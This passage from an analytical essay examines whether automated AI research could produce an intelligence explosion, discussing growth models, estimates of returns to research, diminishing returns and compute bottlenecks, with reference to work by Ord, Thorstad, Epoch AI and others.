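Software quality doubles nine times in both cases, a 512-fold increase. This takes less than a year and a half in the accelerating case and a little over six years in the slowing case. An observer would have trouble telling the two cases apart during the first few months.

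The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. Growth economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, as if they helped one another more than they got in one another's way. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, β is about 0.72. Progress still accelerates, with each doubling taking 82% as long as the last, but it becomes ten times faster after about 23 months instead of 17.

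A company could also deliberately weaken the loop by giving some of its automated researchers other work, such as safety research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how many researchers it would have to divert, using the same values of λ and β. Diverting a fixed share only delays the acceleration. Diverting half, for example, makes everything take about 2.6 times as long. To hold growth to a steady exponential, the company would have to divert an increasing share, reaching 47% when software is ten times better than at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times better. This would be a motivational defeater in Chalmers's terms, and it would put the company at a serious disadvantage to its competitors.

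### Why the example reaches infinity

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 0.763 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or 19 months, so the model has a finite-time singularity. Li and colleagues also calculate that the singularity would come at 16.65 months if 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate. Because progress also speeds up during the first doubling, that doubling would take only 3.9 months.

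Neither date is a forecast. In the model, the twentieth doubling would take about 19 hours, but companies currently need three months or more for a large training run. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, as Chan and colleagues note, and hardware can only run so fast. As software approaches its physical limits, r must eventually fall below 1. The equation treats r as a constant, so it can't show when this happens.

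In a well-known precedent from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite a month before that date. The curve had described a long stretch of history fairly well, but it failed because whatever had kept growth accelerating did not last.

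Ord nevertheless defends such models. A model that breaks down shortly before its singularity may be wrong about only the last few weeks, and by then it may already have described a very large rise in ability. The singularity then marks a date before which something missing from the equation must take over. This defense is reasonable if the breakdown comes late, but the equation is uncertain well before the singularity. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested it against growth of a few percent a year, and that it may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labor. If the equation is taken literally with λ = 1.40, a hundredfold increase in research effort would make progress about 630 times faster. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on how much research can proceed in parallel, which the conventional model leaves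 out.

The date is also very sensitive to r. Li and colleagues gave r a range of values matching one published estimate and looked only at the cases where r is above 1. The median time to infinity was 17.3 months, but the time was more than five years in 15% of those cases and more than ten in 7%. If r is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates so gradually that for years it looks like ordinary growth. Finding that r is above 1 therefore does not by itself support the word "soon" in the inference.

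### Adding up the feedback loops

The derivation of r assumes that a 1% improvement in software always yields 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption. They draw AI progress as a diagram with arrows from inputs to outputs and give each arrow an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%.

Their baseline model contains two loops. In the first, the level of algorithmic efficiency directly affects how fast people and machines find further improvements, usually by making them harder to find. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithmic efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find new improvements.

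The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and that 1% more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%. The strength of the loop is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The sum of the strengths of all the loops is the percentage by which a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of improvement. If the sum is above 1, the rate of improvement rises by a larger percentage than efficiency, so the growth rate goes up and progress accelerates. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

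The condition r > 1 is a special case of the growth equation, with a direct loop of strength 1 − β and a core loop of strength λ. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, the total is −0.01 + 1.40 = 1.39. As Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, some writers state the condition as a sum and others as a fraction, but the two are equivalent. Confusingly, Ord uses r for the sum, 1 + λ − β, rather than the ratio, λ/β. Both are about 1.39 in this example because β is close to 1. In general they differ, but whenever one exceeds 1, so does the other.

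A high estimate of r, the returns to research, is not enough to establish that automated research would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition for acceleration into a product of three factors that must exceed 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1.39, the other two factors multiplied together have to exceed 0.72. If 1% better software produces only 0.6% more effective research, perhaps because a shortage of chips delays experiments or because people still do part of the work, the full product is 0.83 and progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues also turn the condition into a threshold that can be tested against company records, which is a 15% rise in research productivity for each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities.

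The elasticities can also change as progress continues. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute tenfold reduces the total from 100 units to 55, but cutting it a thousandfold only reduces the total to about 50. At the start, a 1% improvement in the process reduces total compute by about 0.5%, but by the end it has almost no effect. Progress can therefore satisfy the condition at first and later fail to, which is how the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe end.

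More loops can also push the total up, including the economic one, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips and data. Several quantities then grow at once, so the calculation uses a table of how strongly each one speeds the growth of the others. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for how strongly the whole system feeds back on itself, exceeds 1. Under some simplifying assumptions, this number is again a sum, with one term for the software loop, one for spending on training compute and data, and one for spending on research compute. If the software loop contributed 0.8 and the economic loops 0.3, neither would produce an acceleration alone, but together they would. AI progress as a whole could therefore accelerate even if the software loop alone were too weak to cause it.

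### The time to go once round the loop

Both versions of the condition treat feedback as continuous, so that any improvement speeds up research at once. In practice, a company has to find the improvement, build it into a system and put the system to work. Ord calls this delay the "generation time". It may be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for a change to pretraining, and decades for a new method of making chips.

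If every trip round the loop takes the same time, say three months, only four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount to software quality, so quality is finite at any given time, however large the gains. The same holds if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum.

For a finite-time singularity, Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient:

- **The generation times add up to a finite total.** They do if each trip takes half as long as the last, but not if the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* as long as the first.
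- **The gains add up without limit.** They don't have to grow. Adding the same small amount on every trip is enough, and even shrinking gains will do if they shrink slowly.

Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing to meet the other. Even enormous gains from each round of self-improvement won't produce a singularity unless the rounds get shorter fast enough, and if they do, tiny gains are sufficient.

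This result distinguishes generation time from doubling time, the measure most discussions use. A loop could take three months on every pass but double software quality on the first, multiply it by 4 on the second, by 16 on the third and by 256 on the fourth. The doubling time would fall from 3 months to 1.5, then to 0.75, and continue towards zero. The loop would never reach a singularity, although the reasoning in the worked example predicts one within six months. After a year, quality would have risen by a factor of 2^15, or about 33,000.

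Growth can be faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Continuous equations can produce such growth, but only in a narrow range of cases. If dA/dt is A × log A, for example, A grows as a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. Ord thinks this could happen if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. He considers it little more than a curiosity in models that leave out generation time. In models that include it, strong returns normally produce this kind of growth, and a true singularity is the exception.

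Li and colleagues reach a similar result with the growth equation itself. They assume that an improvement adds to research effort only after a fixed deployment delay. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r. With a delay of three months and r = 1.39, the number of doublings so far would itself double about every 6.4 months in the long run, so going from 40 doublings to 80 would take about as long as going from 20 to 40. The proof requires every improvement to go through this delay, so it doesn't cover a company that also has faster ways of improving its research.

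How far generation time can fall is an empirical question. In a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson (2025) estimates that retraining would make an explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30 days. Progress still accelerates in this analysis because training runs get shorter as software improves. Ord expects training runs to reach a minimum length, which is compatible with Davidson's analysis because they could shrink a great deal first.

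Ord sketches one possible path, in which AI progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the loop, generation time falls and the growth rate rises. When generation time reaches its minimum, progress becomes a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off as software nears some limit. On this path, the standard growth equation could fit well while the growth rate is rising and then fail, without any warning in the earlier data. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or exclude a singularity from returns measured over a limited period. A total above 1 in the loop calculation is evidence that progress is accelerating now, but only weak evidence about how far the acceleration will go.

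Even a real singularity might be unremarkable, depending on what A measures. If A is the average time a system works on a set of tasks before making a mistake, A becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on them. The same system's percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. Ord gives a similar warning about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR tests, but would not show that the system was superhuman at anything else.

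Changing to a logarithmic scale, which caused trouble for Chalmers's argument, does not affect whether there is a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But the change can make faster-than-exponential growth look ordinary.

Progress can be dangerously fast without a singularity or an r above 1. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. The slowing case with r = 0.80 can produce something similar. Suppose full automation immediately makes progress ten times faster, because the automated workforce is so much larger than the human one, and each doubling of software quality then takes 15% longer than the last. The first doubling takes about two weeks instead of 4.5 months. Software quality doubles eleven times in the first eleven months, which would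 have taken more than four years at the old pace. This is an intelligence explosion by the broad definition, even though progress slows from the first day.

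## Whether improvements become harder to find

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that ideas get harder to find as a field matures. They disagree about how fast this happens in AI, and whether a growing automated workforce could make up for it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reason to expect that it could do so for long enough to produce machines far beyond human ability.

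### Thorstad's case

Thorstad argues against the strong claim that self-improving machines will gain general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. Thorstad's 2022 working paper of the same title called the growth assumptions "implausible". The published version calls them "undersupported", which is a claim about the burden of proof.

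In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like this deserves a low probability until someone produces very strong evidence for it. That is a reasonable response to Bostrom's model, but it has less force against an intelligence explosion in the broad sense, which only requires AI to compress years of progress into months. The computation needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold over seven years, with people doing most of the research, so growth of nearly three orders of magnitude has a precedent in this field. But that growth was in efficiency, and Thorstad could fairly ask how gains in efficiency turn into gains in intelligence.

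Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are near the surface and easily fooled, and the ones left behind are deeper and warier. Thorstad cites three fields:

- **Drugs.** A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
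- **Farming.** Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Each dollar therefore bought roughly half as much growth.
- **Computer chips.** The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a trend known as Moore's law. Over the same period, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so the industry had to put in about eighteen times as much research to keep the pace.

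The chip figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the rate of progress in a field with the amount of research going into it, and found that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress required more and more research. The drug and farming figures above come from other studies.

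Thorstad also considers whether AI systems doing the research could avoid this difficulty. They could cope better with one of its causes, the amount a newcomer has to learn before contributing. But Thorstad argues that the supply of easy discoveries depends on the research problem and not on who is working on it, so replacing people with machines won't replenish that supply.

Two further objections are that bottlenecks in algorithms and limits on hardware might hold back progress even if researchers keep finding new ideas. An algorithm can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If engineers made nine tenths of the work instantaneous but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole would run only ten times faster. As for hardware, denser chips use more energy and risk overheating, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. These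 hardware limits matter less for the software route to an explosion, which assumes that hardware stays fixed. But Thorstad suggests that algorithms such as search and neural networks may also be near their best possible performance, because people have worked on them for so long. The gains since 2019 count against this, though they don't show how much further improvement is possible.

The last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that produce it. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence had grown as fast as hardware improved, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which is hard to believe.

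But whether linear progress is slow depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. For self-improvement, the useful measure is how much additional research a given gain in performance makes possible, which chess ratings don't show.

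Thorstad uses the same reasoning to reply to Chalmers and Bostrom. Thorstad answers that Chalmers's example of Alan Turing is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom argued that progress would be quick because, for example, engineers could easily streamline the first computer emulation of a brain, or give an AI far more to read. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence.

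### Why diminishing returns do not settle the question

The usual reply is that, although each improvement is harder than the last, what matters is whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a simple model. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers.

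Suppose that the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the eighteen. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose that the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. The first three doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and in the model all later doublings would also finish within eight months of the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the one before, which is the condition that r exceeds 1. In the first case r is about 0.63, and in the second it is about 1.7.

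The chip industry illustrates the distinction. The transistor count doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is about 21 doublings, while research increased eighteenfold, which is only about four. The ratio of the two gives an r of about 5, so each doubling of the transistor count needed only around 14% more research than the last. Thorstad's clearest example of declining research productivity therefore has an r far above 1. Progress still wasn't explosive, because people did the research, and their number did not rise in proportion to the number of transistors.

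This figure overstates the case for an explosion, however. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's team measured research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as salaries. An explosion driven by software would add researchers without adding equipment, so the relevant r is lower. The figure still shows that a steep fall in research productivity can't by itself rule out acceleration. Thorstad is right that even slightly diminishing returns, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would greatly slow progress, but the workforce would also compound over those rounds.

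### Estimates of r for AI software

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, then at Epoch AI, estimated r for several kinds of software. In 2025 Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort, although Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors. They made a separate estimate from OpenAI's spending and staff numbers. The table includes a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues from similar company data.

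| Estimate | Field or data | Central value of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI, from papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | See below |
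| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and compute | About 0.96 | |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Leading companies' staff and compute | About 1 | |

Ho and Whitfill's estimates from papers have 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Language models, the most relevant field, have the highest central estimate and the only interval entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but they warn that the data are limited.

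The estimates from company data are lower because they count computing power as an input. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, and they give compute a weight of two thirds, its share of research spending. Software efficiency tripled each year over the same period, slightly slower than the combined inputs grew. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff, experimental compute and efficiency all triple each year, so their r is exactly 1.

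That round number depends heavily on how fast software is improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that nearly all the evidence points to efficiency growing several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but that the estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. If research effort triples each year, r is 0.83 when efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year and 2.1 when it improves tenfold. Both rates appear in the literature, although the slower one covers only pretraining and the faster one covers everything that goes into a model.

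The finding that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining also depends partly on r, which nobody knows to within a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain itself if each point on the capabilities index raised research productivity by 15%, assuming that r is 1. They estimate the actual increase at about 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported getting four times as much done with AI, spread over the 16 points that Claude gained in the preceding period. They think the survey figure is probably too high, so the true increase may be lower. But if r were 1.9, as in the central estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a 9% increase would be just enough.

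### Which way the errors run

Several weaknesses probably make the estimates too high. AI companies were rapidly adding chips throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from the additional hardware or required it. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower when compute is fixed. People also tend to estimate r in fields where there is progress to measure, so the results may be a poor guide to a new kind of AI built on different algorithms. Forethought cites a study of algorithms in general in which nearly half of the families had seen essentially no gains in efficiency over several decades.

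Other weaknesses make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates cover only pretraining and leave out improvements in later training, prompting and the software that lets a model use tools. The assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one also lowers the estimates.

Counting papers could bias the estimate in either direction. Language models draw heavily on other fields. For example, their residual connections, which pass information around layers of a network, owe much to computer vision. A count of language research alone misses that work, while a count of all AI research includes much that never helped language models. Missing some researchers wouldn't matter if their numbers grew at the same rate as everyone else's, because r depends on growth rather than totals. Company data probably overstate the growth of research effort, because companies also draw on academic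 research, which has grown more slowly. That would make the estimate of r too low.

The estimates use the computation needed to train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the computation needed to run the model. Nobody knows whether research on reducing the two has similar returns.

A more technical problem with Ho and Whitfill's method is that they had to assume steady progress, because they had only an average rate for each field, not a year-by-year record. An average gives some information about the ratio of λ to β, but very little about either one separately. So the λ of 1.40 in the earlier worked example deserves little weight, as does the resulting prediction that progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months.

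Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers also applies here. Every estimate of r comes from a particular period, and a value above 1 in that period is weak evidence about returns after another hundredfold improvement.

### Whether AI takes only the easy improvements

All of these estimates describe research done mostly by people. AI might run out of improvements sooner, because it finds the easy ones quickly and can't find the rest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples from a tree. A person works slowly but can reach every apple, while an AI agent works quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches.

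Let q be the share of the apples within the agent's reach. Let h be the amount of human effort and a the amount of agent effort, each multiplied by how fast that kind of worker finds apples. Then:

share of apples left = q × e^(−h−a) + (1 − q) × e^(−h)

Both agents and people can pick the apples on the low branches, which are a share q of the total, but only people can reach the rest. If q is 0.6 and people do nothing, one unit of agent effort leaves 62% of the apples and two units leave 48%, but no amount leaves less than 40%. Two units of human effort leave 14%. The agent may be ahead at first because it costs less, but the person eventually overtakes it.

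The model implies that a new generation of AI brings a single jump in progress. Once the agents have found the improvements they can, people go back to working on the rest and make the same proportional progress as before. The next generation can then find slightly harder improvements, which brings another jump. An agent's contributions also don't add up the way a person's do. Cunningham and Shetty judged that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month, but running the same agent twice would not double the improvement.

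The best evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. In October 2024 a human contestant introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights, which cut the time by 21%. Developers have since used it in much larger models. When Cunningham and Shetty wrote, AI had helped with four of the records. Two that they describe saved about 1% each, one by replacing slow code with a faster library call and the other by combining two operations into one.

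Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, ran a similar test in March 2026. Over two days, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small model's training and found about 20 that worked. Together, these cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed all of them but didn't consider any groundbreaking.

This evidence supports the model fairly well for the AI of early 2026, but it is nine months old, and companies have released several generations of AI systems since. The model predicts that later agents will be able to find harder improvements, so its practical importance depends on how fast that ability grows. Cunningham and Shetty leave out some things that would help AI, including its use as an assistant to human researchers and the chance that a human discovery opens up new easy improvements. They also leave out the shortage of chips for experiments, which would hold AI back.

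In a second version of the model, which allows for self-improvement, each generation's reach depends on how many apples earlier generations and people have picked. Suppose that picking another 1% of the apples lets the next generation reach 2% further up the tree. If that new stretch holds more than 1% of the apples, the next step is larger and the process sustains itself. If it holds less than 1%, the steps shrink and the agents stall. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond AI's current reach, and the history of human research provides little evidence about that.

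The apple-picking model is therefore a serious objection to the claim that an intelligence explosion must soon follow once AI contributes to research. It is a weaker objection to an explosion after full automation of AI research. By definition, AI at that point can do everything that human researchers do, so it can find any improvement they could. The ordinary difficulty of finding new ideas remains, but r already measures it. The model also shows that an r estimated from human research does not apply to agents that can do only part of the work. Two companies with equally efficient software could have very different prospects if agents have already found the easy improvements at only one of them.

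### How far the evidence supports an r above 1

An r above 1 is plausible but far from established. Estimates that ignore computing power are mostly above 1, while those that include it are close to 1. The estimates that include it also cover a period when the number of chips grew as fast as the number of researchers, which would not happen in an explosion driven by software alone. Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case in which extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research input, holding it fixed cuts r to a third of its value. Their highest central estimate falls from 1.9 to 0.63, and their other estimates also fall below 1.

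This correction may be too large, since better researchers may learn more from each experiment or need fewer of them. But it is larger than the gap between any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and the threshold, so the historical data don't justify confidence in either direction. If the objection rests on diminishing returns alone, the data don't support Thorstad's view that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, nor do they support treating acceleration after full automation as the default and asking skeptics to explain what would stop it.

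Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing records and should run experiments instead. They propose three:

- **Separate data from algorithms.** Researchers would train models with different combinations of older and newer algorithms and data, to see how much of the progress comes from each. If most of it comes from better data, an explosion driven by software looks less likely, unless AI can produce the data itself.
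- **Vary the supply of chips.** A company would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. If teams with few chips do nearly as well as the others, automated researchers could make progress on fixed hardware.
- **Test small discoveries at large scale.** Researchers would check how often an improvement found in a small training run still works in a big one. If it usually does, cheap experiments can replace expensive ones.

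The last test requires enough computing power for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could run it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labor as well as the number of chips, and replacing some human researchers with AI agents to reduce the cost. They also want companies to publish how much they spend on running AI for their own research, because they found no public data on this. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, and they would cover only a doubling, whereas full automation might multiply the workforce a thousandfold.

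## Whether compute, data or time hold research back

Fully automating AI research would increase research labor much faster than computing power. The estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are therefore a good guide to an intelligence explosion only if more labor can make up for a shortage of computing power.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how well one input can replace another. Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Taxis and drivers are almost perfect complements, with a σ near 0, because a hundred drivers sharing one taxi carry hardly more passengers than three would. In AI research, labor could substitute for experimental compute if researchers chose their experiments more carefully or learned more from small ones. Labor and compute are complements if every good idea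 eventually needs a large test.

A standard formula combines experimental compute K and labor L into research effort F. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

F = (½K^p + ½L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows what happens to research effort when labor rises and compute stays fixed. Effort starts at 1 in every row.

| σ | Labor rises 100-fold | Labor rises 10,000-fold | Ceiling |
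|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy substitution) | 30 | 2,550 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 0.5 (poor substitution) | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is 0.5, a workforce a hundred times larger does not quite double research effort, and adding more workers after that has almost no effect. There is also a ceiling when σ is 0.9, but research could speed up enormously before reaching it.

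In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what each case implies for software progress on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the condition for runaway growth is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is that r times labor's share of research input exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, growth runs away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

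### Two answers from the same records

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate is 2.58, which would make labor and compute good substitutes.

Their second specification assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, so it counts how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, so labor and experiments look like perfect complements.

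The answer flips because experiments became more expensive while compute became cheaper. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models take a hundred times more of it to train. An experiment at a tenth of frontier scale then costs ten times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute throughout the period. If compute is the right measure, that share grew as the price fell, as it would if compute could substitute for researchers. If the right measure is experiments, the share grew even though the price rose, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them.

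Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second specification, this assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The first estimate drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though the difference is within the margin of error.

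More efficient software doesn't get round the limit in the second specification, because it increases effective compute for research and for training by the same factor. Learning more from small experiments might. If results at a thousandth of frontier scale carry over to full scale, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-scale experiment would take. Companies already do some of this, and according to Kaplan they can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be. But a fixed ability to extrapolate multiplies the number of experiments only once. To get round the limit, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, and nobody has shown that they can.

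More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, where progress has roughly doubled in speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labor from AI produced this speed-up without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A bottleneck could still appear later, which is the version Davidson has always found most plausible.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) casts doubt on even the first point. A company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's experience is weaker evidence that labor can replace compute.

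Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. This corresponds to a σ of 1. With compute fixed, a hundredfold increase in labor would make progress about 12.6 times faster, so a year's progress would take about a month. The acceleration would sustain itself only if r exceeded about 1.8, and most estimates for AI research are lower. A shortage of compute could therefore prevent runaway growth but still allow an intelligence explosion in the broad sense.

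### Software gains that need large training runs

Hardware may also limit software progress because some improvements only produce gains in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed modern components from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, which the team took from published studies, added less than another tenfold.

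Most of the missing gain came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. In small experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target level of performance rose. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, it reaches 352-fold. The second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate gave a 3.7-fold gain at the same scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct. At a very small scale, the total gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

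The 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation, and a small error in the trend would change it considerably. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless regard it as conclusive evidence that past software progress favored large training runs.

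If so, the usual estimates of r are too high for a software-driven explosion, because companies credited software improvements with gains that depended partly on later increases in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare each model with a recent one.

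Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations and the next year's model with 3 × 10^25. The old algorithms would need 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the apparent gain in efficiency is 3.3-fold. If the company tests the new algorithms with only 10^25 operations, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, and the gain is 2.5-fold.

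Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, that difference lowers r by about a quarter in this example, so an r of 1.2 would become 0.91. The real correction could be smaller or larger, but many estimates of r are close enough to 1 for a correction of this size to matter.

Scale also makes improvements harder to discover. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could perform worse than its rivals in small tests but better in large ones. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises this problem for an automated workforce on fixed hardware. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, each researcher can run only very small experiments, which are the most likely to miss such an algorithm.

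Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way round this. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If their hardware stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do. This is reasonable, but no leading company has had to try it, so nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

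The best evidence that software can advance without ever-larger training runs comes from Anthropic. In December 2026 Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter in the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that, because Kaplan wrote "most", the most capable models may have used more. Even so, his figures are evidence against the idea that software progress stalls as soon as training runs stop growing.

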